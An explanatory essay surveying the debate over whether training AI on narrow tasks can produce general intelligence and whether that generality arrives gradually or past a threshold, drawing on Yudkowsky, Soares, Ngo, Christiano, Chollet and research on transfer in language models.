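# Can narrow training add up to general intelligence?

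## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Can a learner trained on particular tasks come to master fields that nothing in its training prepared it for? If so, does that breadth build up gradually or arrive at a threshold? People have long asked how human evolution produced such breadth. The human brain evolved while our ancestors tracked game, lived in small groups and rarely had to build anything harder than a spear, yet people now design submarines, passenger jets and moon rockets. The question now applies to machines too, since developers train AI systems on chosen tasks and then find that some of them can do other things as well.

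Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humans with specialized animals in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, they write, but the falcon would drown and the whale cannot fly. Humans have no instinct for flying or deep diving, yet they build machines that take them faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that humans spread from the African savannah into deserts, tundra, tropical forests and ocean islands, and attributes this to general cognitive flexibility. That may give the individual mind too much credit, because nobody designs a rocket from nothing. People inherit knowledge and technique that grow as each generation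 learns from the last and adds to it, which researchers call cumulative culture. Still, a species has to be able to learn the technique, and no other animal has learned aeronautics from humans.

### General by degrees

Domain-specific learning is driven by data or reward from one kind of task, such as chess, mathematics problems or foraging. General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well in many different domains, including ones the learner was not shaped for. A domain is non-ancestral for a learner if it played no part in the selection or training that shaped that learner. Engineering and calculus are non-ancestral for humans, even though engineers spend years studying both. An account of general intelligence has to explain why this studying works.

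The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could not even play checkers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that it had neither the data nor the architecture for any domain other than chess. Humans are plainly more general than Deep Blue, but the comparison doesn't show how general they are.

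Some researchers think humans are hardly general at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are good at what mattered for their survival and mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who now loses easily to an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that people who argue this confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

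Human intelligence is indeed not universal, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. But their comparison with Deep Blue still holds, because generality comes in degrees and a human has far more of it than a chess computer or a mouse. Goldfeder and colleagues also hold that people adapt superbly only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, which is hard to reconcile with the moon rocket. Either rocketry falls outside that range and humans adapt well beyond it, or rocketry falls inside it under some more abstract description, and then foraging and rocketry have something important in common. Much of the dispute is over that second possibility.

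Nobody has a precise measure of generality. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no mature formal theory of it exists, and that they cannot turn "a wider range of environments" into a formal definition because they have no way to quantify environments and challenges.

### Having skills and gaining them

A system can be broad because it has many skills, or because it readily picks up new ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the difference with a story about two people new to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs one at a time, learning separate directions to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it.

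Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, and Beth spends more time planning hers. But somewhere new without directions, Alice is lost, while Beth can still plan a route. Beth can also work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town, which no list of routes would help with. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from such cases that we should judge generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Beth has more of what *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* calls a "meta-capability", a capacity that makes other capabilities easier to acquire.

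Counting skills is still useful. The companion page *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* grants that if one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, it makes little sense to ask which is smarter. But if one sister is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it would be silly to call them equal. A machine that could do two thousand jobs would matter enormously even if it could not learn another.

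Definitions of advanced AI divide along the same line. Some describe what a system can already do and others what it can learn to do, and Goldfeder and colleagues use this distinction as one of the two axes on which they sort the field. The best-known definition based on learning is from the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. By that definition, a system that needed a million games to play well is less intelligent than one that plays equally well after ten, if both began with the same built-in knowledge.

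Governments tend to use a less demanding term, "general-purpose AI". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply it to any model or system that can perform a variety of tasks. They include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because biologists can adapt such models to several related jobs. A system can be general-purpose in this sense and have very little general intelligence.

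### Two ways of building broad ability

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew the same contrast between two ways of building AI. In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. He compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers must still design each application. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training by reusing what it learned elsewhere. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and then set records on several other language tasks without being trained for them. He also put humans in this category, because almost everything that evolution and childhood train people to do differs from their adult jobs.

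Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars before a generalisation-based approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. His example of a job that needs generalisation was chief executive. There are too few chief executives to supply the training data, and each decision depends on the company, its rivals, its government and the next few decades, which a simulation is unlikely to capture. A machine that does the job well will probably have learned how by doing other tasks.

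He called the distinction a spectrum because the line between one task and the next is partly arbitrary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, trained only by playing against itself, and then played against opponents with quite different strategies and styles. Beating humans could count as the same task it had practised, or as a new task to which it generalised. The choice matters little here because the two tasks are so alike, but it matters a great deal when the tasks are as far apart as following instructions in a simulated world and managing a company.

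A second way to misjudge how general such a program is would be to confuse it with its training method. Yudkowsky and Soares rank AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that mastered Go, above Deep Blue because a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and the same approach excelled at Atari video games. That difference is real, but the generality is in the training method. DeepMind had to run the training afresh for each game, and a network that had mastered Go could not play chess. These programs are therefore still close to the task-based end of Ngo's spectrum, although their training method was unusually good.

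### How developers train a language model

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is called a base model, though researchers also use the term more loosely for any model before the further training they want to study.

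Further training comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples, such as solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on the results. For a mathematics problem, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is right.

Either kind of training can be as narrow as the developer likes, but the model has already been pretrained on data from all over the internet, including a good deal of engineering. Engineering is therefore part of a language model's past training, whereas it was not part of the environment in which human foragers evolved. If a model does well at engineering after extra training in mathematics, the reason may be what it learned in pretraining.

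Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is positive if the training helps and negative if it harms. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) distinguishes forward transfer, where earlier learning helps with a new task, from backward transfer, where a new task improves performance on old ones. Neither is guaranteed, and *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers routinely find forward transfer to be absent or negative on modern language-model benchmarks.

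In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how much a model's gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They divide its average percentage gain over its base model on a group of non-mathematical tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics, then multiply by 100. A score of 50 means the model gained 0.5% elsewhere for every 1% it gained in mathematics, and a score below zero means it got worse elsewhere while its mathematics improved.

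Forgetting is the loss of an existing ability caused by training on something else. Researchers call it catastrophic when the loss is sharp. Huan and colleagues produced a clear case by fine-tuning a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 60.4 to 85.0, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 69.2 to 42.3. When they instead used reinforcement learning on the same problems, the mathematics score reached 87.8 and the instruction score barely changed, at 70.0. The data was equally narrow both times, so the effects of narrow training can depend on the training method.

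### Two questions and four positions

People who argue about narrow training and general intelligence often conflate whether narrow training is enough to produce breadth with whether breadth comes gradually. Narrow training could be enough even if breadth comes suddenly. Training on particular tasks might add little breadth for a long time, then add a great deal at once when the learner finds a reusable way of thinking.

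Suppose we extend the supplement's story and Alice keeps memorising routes for years. At some point she might suddenly combine them into a map. This is roughly the view that broad ability rests on a common core, a set of mental operations shared by many tasks that look different on the surface. Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate. On Ngo's view, Alice would build the map gradually. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, an exchange with Yudkowsky, he describes a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argues that anyone who must memorise more and more patterns has to start understanding them more abstractly. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the task-based approach can reach superhuman performance on a range of complex work, so a town with enough Alices may not need anyone with a map. On a view like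 Chollet's, memorising more routes does not by itself give Alice a map.

| Position | Is narrow training enough to produce breadth? | Does breadth come gradually? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability rests on a common core | Yes, if the tasks are demanding enough to make the learner find the core | No, most of it arrives past a threshold |
| Broad ability builds up by degrees | Yes, given enough tasks and enough variety | Yes |
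| Many separate skills are enough | Yes for a collection of systems, none of which has to be general | Yes, task by task |
| Adding skills does not make a learner | No | Skills pile up gradually, but the ability to gain new ones does not grow with them |

AI safety researchers care about the first question because it bears on whether an AI can be useful in one field without being capable in others. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky is "pretty fine" with a machine that proves the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, but much less so with one that designs nanomachinery. The second question bears on how much warning there will be. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to AI that far surpasses people at everything. One critic in the comments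 under the essay thinks a three-year window of near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

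## The view that broad ability rests on a common core

Yudkowsky was already arguing in 2008 that broad ability rests on a common core of shared mental operations. Much of the detail comes from a series of online chats in September 2021, moderated by Soares, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky debated AI risk. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one of his arguments in the chats his main one, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. Ngo doubted whether the abilities are so closely linked. He thought an AI might become far better than people at mathematics or science while lacking much of what makes people effective in the rest of the world.

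### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they can learn a far wider range of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Humans also outdo chimpanzees in many fields at once, including shipbuilding, metalwork and mathematics.

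Evolution cannot have prepared humans for these fields one by one, since proving theorems, for example, did not help our distant ancestors have more children. The changes evolution did make must therefore help with many fields at once. That is possible only if the fields, or at least the ways humans work in them, share subproblems that are hard to see from outside. A mind that gets better at those subproblems gets better at many fields, including some that do not exist yet.

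Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI might understand the world much better than people do and still be much less inclined to act in it. Yudkowsky replied that people ask for one ability without another because they don't know what the two have in common. As a hint that abilities are connected, he pointed out that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars with brain regions that evolved for other work.

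Advocates of the view also ask us to imagine an ancient Greek comparing a ship's captain with a smith. Most of what a captain knows about ships is useless at a forge, but someone who has learned a little neuroscience can guess at what the two jobs share. Both require breaking a long task into chunks and those chunks into smaller ones, which is one hypothesis about what the cerebral cortex does. Both also require correcting movements while making them, which is a hypothesis about what the cerebellum does. If humans have bigger or better versions of these two structures than chimpanzees, that would help explain why humans are better at both jobs. The advocates admit that this illustration is crude and that the real list of shared operations must be longer and messier.

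Humans' advantage over chimpanzees in so many fields strongly suggests that these abilities have something in common, but it doesn't show what that is. A species that was merely very good at learning from others would also outperform chimpanzees in many fields, and much of the common core would then be a talent for acquiring culture.

### Red cars and blue cars

If abilities overlap this much, it should be hard to build a machine that has one and lacks its neighbours. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a system that drives red cars. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The patterns it finds for driving red cars will be very close to those needed for blue ones, so a developer who trains for red cars gets the blue-car ability "whether you like it or not". The developer could train the system to refuse to drive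 blue cars. With enough understanding, someone could even build a red-car driver that was unable to drive them, but that would take deliberate work, and the first successful red-car driver could probably drive blue cars too.

Everyone agrees that driving red cars and driving blue cars take much the same skill, but people disagree about whether mathematics and engineering, or engineering and manipulating people, are as closely related. The metaphor can't settle this, as the people who use it know. They reject two extreme positions. The first is that driving red cars and driving blue cars have nothing in common, because the two sets of cars don't overlap and never meet exactly the same situations. But a driver who can handle any blue car on any road must be ready for a range of situations, and red cars present the same range. The second is that no machine could play tic-tac-toe without the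 full generality of a human mind. But programs play Go at a superhuman level without it, so specialised methods clearly work for some tasks.

Between these extremes, the dispute is one of degree. It concerns how far the problems we care about break down into the same subproblems, and how efficient general thinking is at solving them compared with a method built for the purpose. Yudkowsky gave an answer of this kind when he considered whether an AI could be superb at designing molecular machines but no better than people at understanding and manipulating humans. "Perhaps, but not by default," he said, adding that he was not sure he could explain how he knew.

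### How handaxes could lead to theorems

The common-core view doesn't require broad training. Ngo asked why training should produce general minds when so many other kinds of mind would also score well. Yudkowsky answered that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to find patterns that overlap and work together. He said many kinds of search will find such patterns before they find a separate solution to every subproblem. He added that this depends on how strongly training optimizes the system and whether the system can respond to that optimization at all.

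Yudkowsky's example was a speculative story about human evolution, in which intelligence became more general while the goal of reproduction and the savannah environment stayed the same. Early gains in intelligence may have come from something as narrow as sexual selection for neatly chipped flint handaxes. At some point the best way to have more descendants was to outwit other humans, so selection began to favour people who could model other minds. A brain that can model other people can use the same ability to examine its own thinking, and Yudkowsky thinks this did much to make human intelligence general.

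Yudkowsky used the story to answer a test that Ngo had proposed. Ngo imagined an AI trained to design molecular machines and suggested asking how much extra reward it would get from learning to model humans, compared with getting better at its job. If the answer is very little, the AI might never learn about humans. Yudkowsky objected that humans got nuclear power because the genes that help with handaxes and scheming also help with building reactors, not because humans were rewarded for building them.

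Ngo replied that this depends on something specific to biology. A genome is too small to carry what the parents learned, so each child has to learn about the world again, and evolution had to produce good learners. A neural network keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next. Yudkowsky had already agreed that the genome's limited capacity helps explain why humans generalise, which weakens the comparison with AI. Human evolution shows that narrow selection can produce breadth, but only under a pressure that AI developers may never apply.

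Yudkowsky observed that no species has evolved to find iron ore, make charcoal and forge itself iron claws, useful as these would be. He took this as a sign that specialised instinct does not easily produce such feats. But it also means that countless species have been through long, narrow selection without becoming general, so even on his account narrow selection produces general intelligence only in unusual conditions.

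### Deep and shallow thinking

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the larger successor to GPT-2. Yudkowsky counted its breadth as a point against the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. But Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an enormous number of memorised "shallow" patterns that interact, and said that natural selection had built humans very differently.

He never defined "deep". The closest he came was describing a search process that considers possible actions, works out what each would lead to, scores the results and picks an action with a high score. He sees this structure in much successful thinking. Mathematicians choose smaller theorems to prove on the way to a larger one. A cat can catch mice in many settings because success and failure have tuned its brain, although it may do little explicit planning. Humans also search through imagined plans,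 which he called part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats do not.

A system can sometimes succeed without such depth. Yudkowsky's example was a machine built to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. If aliens would save the world in return for a proof that a machine could check, he said, it might be worth building a shallow mind that learned a huge number of proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but it could make up for that with a vast memory and a very long search. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view didn't rule it out. Ngo said he had been thinking instead of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky was much more doubtful about that. If people prove theorems by reusing the thinking they apply to handaxes and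 to each other, then a machine that learned to prove theorems in the same way would also have learned much of what it needs to understand handaxes and people.

So training on mathematics alone could produce a shallow prover or a deep mathematician, and their scores might look the same. The two agreed that one way to tell such systems apart is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see if it fails. As an example, Yudkowsky wanted to say he would not be surprised if a future GPT-4 could multiply 27 by 18 but could not find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18 metres. He then admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, had already shown those two abilities to be very close together.

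He cited GPT-3's breadth as evidence that abilities are connected, but he also held that the model lacked the deep patterns, and he did not reconcile the two claims. If shallow patterns can produce that much breadth, breadth in a machine is weak evidence of a core.

### The threshold version

A common core could develop gradually, with a learner getting a little better at the shared operations every day and improving in every field at the same pace. Yudkowsky and Soares describe generality as a matter of degree in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they do expect jumps. Soares wrote in 2021 that he still expected a "phase shift" once AI could make deep enough plans. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems usually contain some thresholds and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they do not know the details. Ngo answered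 that people will smooth the curve for AI by doing whatever the machines cannot yet do.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, goes much further and argues that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it. Its author shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about AI but says the essay does not speak for them.

The main analogy is with Turing-completeness, the all-or-nothing property of being able to carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. According to the essay, human thought has this property because people can build abstractions on top of abstractions, such as treating a crowd of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. With pen and paper, they can in principle model anything that has a mathematical description.

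The essay argues that language models only fill slots in procedures that training has already built. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj will answer 2, though it has surely never seen that variable before. Simple procedures like this one sit below more abstract ones for solving equations, which in turn sit below procedures for mathematical reasoning as a whole. There are similar trees for subjects like physics or philosophy, and together they can cover almost any request. But only further training can add a new procedure, whereas a general intelligence makes its own as it goes. The essay concedes that a large enough tree would eventually amount to general intelligence, but calls this an extremely inefficient way to get there.

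The jump may not be visible at first, because a newly formed general component might have little computing power and the system's older habits might usually override it. The author notes that *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years with a modern-sized brain before building any civilisation.

One critic in the comments under the essay used its analogy against it, arguing that some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, so if minds are like computers, AI might have crossed the threshold decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995. The author replied that a mind first needs a critical mass of concepts and heuristics, and that otherwise the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded. The critic also asked what the world would look like if no threshold existed. The author expected that animals would then do clever things that humans could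 never understand. For example, an octopus might carry out a successful plan whose logic nobody could follow. This is a reasonable argument that humans can understand a very wide range of things, but it doesn't show that the ability to understand came all at once.

Another objection in the same comments is that people used to think logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all needed a general mind, but machines then learned them piece by piece. The essay comes close to agreeing with this, because it attributes all of language models' abilities to pieces and reserves general intelligence for what they cannot yet do.

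A different commenter agreed that universality might be all-or-nothing but saw no reason for ability to leap when a system reaches it, because the underlying qualities, such as how general its learned heuristics are, would probably rise continuously. A system that could build on its own new ideas would improve itself, but AI already improves by helping researchers build better AI, so the commenter saw this as one more feedback loop among several. The author replied that the new loop would be faster because a sufficiently good mind could find new results in existing scientific data without waiting for experiments. As evidence, he cited AI programs that predict protein folding better than any hand-devised method. But those programs are narrow, so they also show that a system can find such results without a general mind.

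A third commenter suggested a model in which general intelligence comes in degrees but also has a threshold. The model uses the sum a + ar + ar² + ar³ and so on, where r is how much each improvement contributes to the next. When r is between 0 and 1, the sum is a/(1 − r), which is 2a at 0.5, 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9. When r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. Steady progress in r therefore yields larger and larger gains and then a runaway. The commenter found it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence, and this model avoids that.

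The binary version is very hard to test. The author considered training a system only on what people knew up to some date, then asking it to make discoveries that people made later. If the gap is short, the system might succeed by combining known ideas. If it runs from 1940 to 2020, most humans would fail too, even though they are supposed to have general intelligence. He had no method for choosing a gap in between.

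### What Yudkowsky expected in 2021

Yudkowsky told Ngo he suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone, meaning making networks like GPT-3 bigger and training them longer, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence. He thought predicting text did not make gradient descent work on deep enough problem-solving patterns. He said he could be wrong.

In the later conversation, Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers. He thought much the same of a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture, more layers and more training. He and Ngo both expected mathematics to need less depth than science. Earlier in the same conversation, Ngo had questioned where Yudkowsky put the limits of shallow AI. Ngo argued that even a "village idiot" has whatever core humans have and is built almost exactly like Einstein, so it would be an odd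 coincidence if the best shallow AI turned out to be better at research than the village idiot but worse than Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limits of shallow AI were below the village idiot too, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

Today's models are not a clean test of these expectations. Yudkowsky doubted that scale alone would be enough, but modern models are not simply GPT-3 with more layers, because developers have since added heavy reinforcement learning. In 2021 he had said that even a mathematician built along the lines of GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. A defender of his view can say that reinforcement learning supplied some of the missing depth, while a critic can say that developers added it to the same kind of network without finding any secret of general intelligence.

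The wording of the forecasts also makes them hard to test. Yudkowsky considered whether people might use shallow systems in any way to produce correct science papers within five years, by 2026. He answered that such a system might have learned shallow things that added up to something deep. Under that reading, a failure would support his view, and a success would show that the system was no longer shallow. He also gave little weight to papers that merely rearrange what others have written, which Ngo said made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

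He admitted that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and that GPT-3 had generalised more than he had claimed machines would when he argued with Hanson. His underestimate of GPT-3's generalisation supported his side of the argument, since it suggested that abilities were even more connected than he had thought. He credited Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with something like a prediction that larger models would generalise in this way.

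### A theory that its author partly withholds

A theory of the core would make this view easier to judge, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal account of generality. Yudkowsky has more specific ideas about how to build a general AI but keeps them private. He told Ngo that if his theory is right, publishing it would help people build something dangerous, and if it is wrong, no sound argument can rest on it. The steps he was willing to name were thinking outside the box, discarding generalisations that had guided one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He hoped these were too vague to be useful to AI developers, but they are also too vague to be used to determine whether a particular machine has the core.

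He offered an argument about ignorance in place of the theory. Someone who can't see inside a watch might think the minute hand and the second hand move for unrelated reasons, when they share a battery and a timing mechanism. He argued that people who don't know how thinking works will likewise see its parts as more separate than they are. Anyone who can predict which way learning more would change their mind should change it now.

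Ngo objected that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people lump abilities together when they do not know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain regions that serve them would too readily assume that any mind that can see can also hear. This removes most of the argument's force, because we can no longer tell which way to correct our guesses when we do not know how a mind works. Ngo's own experience was the reverse of what Yudkowsky had predicted. He had once found the leap from chimpanzees to humans a fairly convincing reason to expect a similar leap in AI. After studying the details, he came to believe that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that nothing similar would happen when people train machines.

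## The view that broad ability builds up by degrees

In September 2021, Ngo argued in writing to Yudkowsky that memorising patterns and understanding them lie on one continuum, and that a learner moves along that continuum little by little as it takes in more about the world. He does not think a learner has to find a special way of thinking before it can become general. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also expects gradual progress, but mostly because of how people develop technology.

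### From storing sums to learning to add

Ngo makes his argument in only a few sentences, which the steps below expand. A learner with finite memory can store a few patterns one by one. To hold many more, it has to compress them, which means storing something shorter from which it can rebuild them. It can do this by finding what the patterns have in common, and by working out one part of a pattern from another instead of storing both.

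Suppose a learner has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums, and it could store them all. If it notices that 37 + 52 and 52 + 37 have the same answer, it needs to store only 5,050. If it then treats the units and the tens as separate columns, it needs no more than the 100 sums of single digits, but it gets only 5,500 of the 10,000 right because it cannot carry when the units add up to ten or more. It could memorise the remaining sums as exceptions, or it could learn to carry, which would let it add numbers far longer than any it has seen.

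The learner in this example relies on both memory and understanding at every stage, and the balance shifts gradually. But a critic could point out that a small step in compression can greatly increase what the learner can do. In the last stage, a learner that adds column by column but cannot carry gets fewer than one in 200 sums of ten-digit numbers right. Once it can carry, it gets them all right.

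Ngo thinks that when the patterns come from the real world, the same process gradually builds a world-model, an internal picture of how things work. A language model could memorise the ending of a travel story, or it could work out that people who leave in the morning on a nine-hour journey will arrive in the evening. The second method also works for journeys that nobody has written about.

Ngo illustrated gradual progress along the continuum with the range from less to more intelligent animals. He excluded humans, whose lead over chimpanzees he attributed largely to culture. He also said his view fits the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's does, but deserves less credit for this because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

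Richard Ngo thinks reasoning is closely related to pattern matching, whereas many people suspect that no amount of pattern matching would ever turn into reasoning. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he agreed that a general AI needs real reasoning. But he counts it as pattern recognition when great scientists borrow metaphors from other fields and when mathematicians picture numbers as objects that interact. He also cited *The Enigma of Reason*, which by his account treats explicit reasoning as matching patterns that have the right kind of justification. If that is correct, reasoning needs no separate machinery, though a network might still absorb a huge number of patterns and remain poor at telling good justifications from bad ones.

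### How far one kind of network can go

Yudkowsky called the claim about memorising more and more patterns "correct", but he denied that networks like GPT-3 could keep learning deeper patterns until they generalised as well as people do from fewer patterns. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that replaced earlier ones for language. He pointed out that those earlier designs had trouble with deeper patterns, and that transformers might have trouble with still deeper ones.

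This could happen with the sums. A learner designed to see only one column at a time could compress its examples into the 100 single-digit sums, but it could never learn to carry, however many examples it saw. Training would still favor further compression, but the learner couldn't achieve it.

Ngo had no strong view on how many new designs AI would need, so he could accept that transformers have such a limit. The remaining disagreement is about how big a change it would take to get past that limit. Ngo understood Yudkowsky to expect a sharp transition, while Ngo expected a series of ordinary improvements to be enough.

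A good test would keep the design fixed, train larger and larger versions on more data, and give them problems less and less like anything in that data. If Ngo is right, each version should solve somewhat less familiar problems than the last could. If Yudkowsky is right, scores on familiar problems would keep rising after larger versions had stopped extending to less familiar ones. Researchers could also count the examples each version needs to learn a new skill, since Yudkowsky's doubt is about generalising from few examples. Developers seldom run such a controlled test, because they change the design, the data and the training method from one model to the next. Their results therefore show the field's overall progress, not how far one design can go.

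Ngo also made a prediction that does not follow from the common-core view. He imagined an AI that was trained only to answer questions and did so as well as a human. He thought that getting it to match people at a range of real-world tasks, without training it for them, would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than teaching an adult to reason about an unfamiliar subject. The AI would have general intelligence but no practice in using it to influence the world.

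Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on his draft, found this unintuitive because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her to share more subtasks than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI which can produce plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor, so the planner and the agent can hardly think very differently. Developers have since trained language models specifically to carry out tasks, which makes the prediction hard to check. Still, someone who believes in gradual progress can expect abilities to be quite separate. In Ngo's view, a learner can be well along the continuum and still need training to apply what it understands.

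### Jobs with too little data

Ngo's 2020 example of the chief executive is meant to show why developers can't train a machine directly for every job, and so need it to generalise. Suppose 500 large companies each make one decisive choice a year for 20 years. That gives 10,000 cases, which is very few by the standards of machine learning, and no two have the same rivals, staff, laws and technology. Nobody can replay a case to see what another choice would have done, and the results may take years to arrive.

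Ngo told Filan that people measure generality in several ways, including the range of environments a system can handle, how few demonstrations it needs for a new task, and whether it can act coherently over days, weeks or months. He thinks these go together. A system can store rules of thumb in a narrow domain with plenty of data, but it has to "get more out of less" when data is scarce, tasks take a long time or environments vary. It cannot memorise how to be a good chief executive, so the skills it needs must come from work where data is plentiful, such as reading about past companies, forecasting, writing, negotiating and running small projects.

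Developers might try to create the missing data. Ngo expected that artificial environments rich enough to teach long-term goals would be hard to build, and real-world feedback on such goals is very slow. Yudkowsky disagreed, because setting a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving it. His argument holds for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is less convincing for running a company, because a useful simulation would have to predict how customers and competitors respond, which is much of what a chief executive needs to know.

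The argument shows how a machine would have to become good at work with little training data, but it does not show that skills from other work will carry over far enough. It also isn't evidence against a common core, since Yudkowsky would say that the core is what carries over. On the gradual view, machines should manage a week-long project tolerably before they manage a department, and a department before a company.

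### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018) argues more generally in *Takeoff speeds* that, for most things people want to build, it is easier to figure out how to build a slightly worse version. If the worse version is almost as useful and many people are trying, he says, someone will build it first. Scott Alexander restates the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writing that if you can build something cool today, you could probably have built something slightly less cool a little earlier.

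Christiano turned this into a forecast about the world economy. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or roughly 2.8% growth a year. He expects it to double over some four-year period, or about 19% growth a year, before it first doubles in one year. People call this a "slow takeoff", but it would be the fastest growth in history, and AI would transform society before anyone had built a machine far beyond human ability.

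The historical record gives him some support. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 debate, describes a study in which Katja Grace and the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. They found ten events that caused large, well-documented jumps. Because the group looked for trends that might contain jumps, the study doesn't show how often jumps normally occur. One reader tried to estimate that rate and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

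Some of the jumps mattered little. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War sent a shell six times higher than anything people had launched before, but had little military use. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without shortening the journey across the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. By the time one could, it was much faster than any ship. A general AI might arrive this way if a machine needs some minimum of ability before it is useful outside familiar tasks.

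Yudkowsky's best objection is that a small change in a design can cause an enormous change in what it does. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the outcome depends on the average number of new neutrons per old one. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves about seven after 5,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 148,000. Yudkowsky said there was an almost-working version of the first reactor, but it existed only an hour before the working one. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI might likewise come a month, or even an hour, before one that is excellent at it. Christiano's premise would then be true, but nobody would get the years of warning he expects.

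Christiano answered that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is thousands of times faster. At that point, doubling the speed of research might take a year, then six months, then three months. The feedback would eventually be explosive, but it would start at a human pace. He also argued that progress gets smoother as an industry grows, because more people are looking for every easy improvement. Yudkowsky thinks this argument underrates secrets, which are important ideas that one team finds and everyone else has missed.

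The history of aeroplanes and guns cannot settle the factual question of how much of the remaining progress depends on such ideas.

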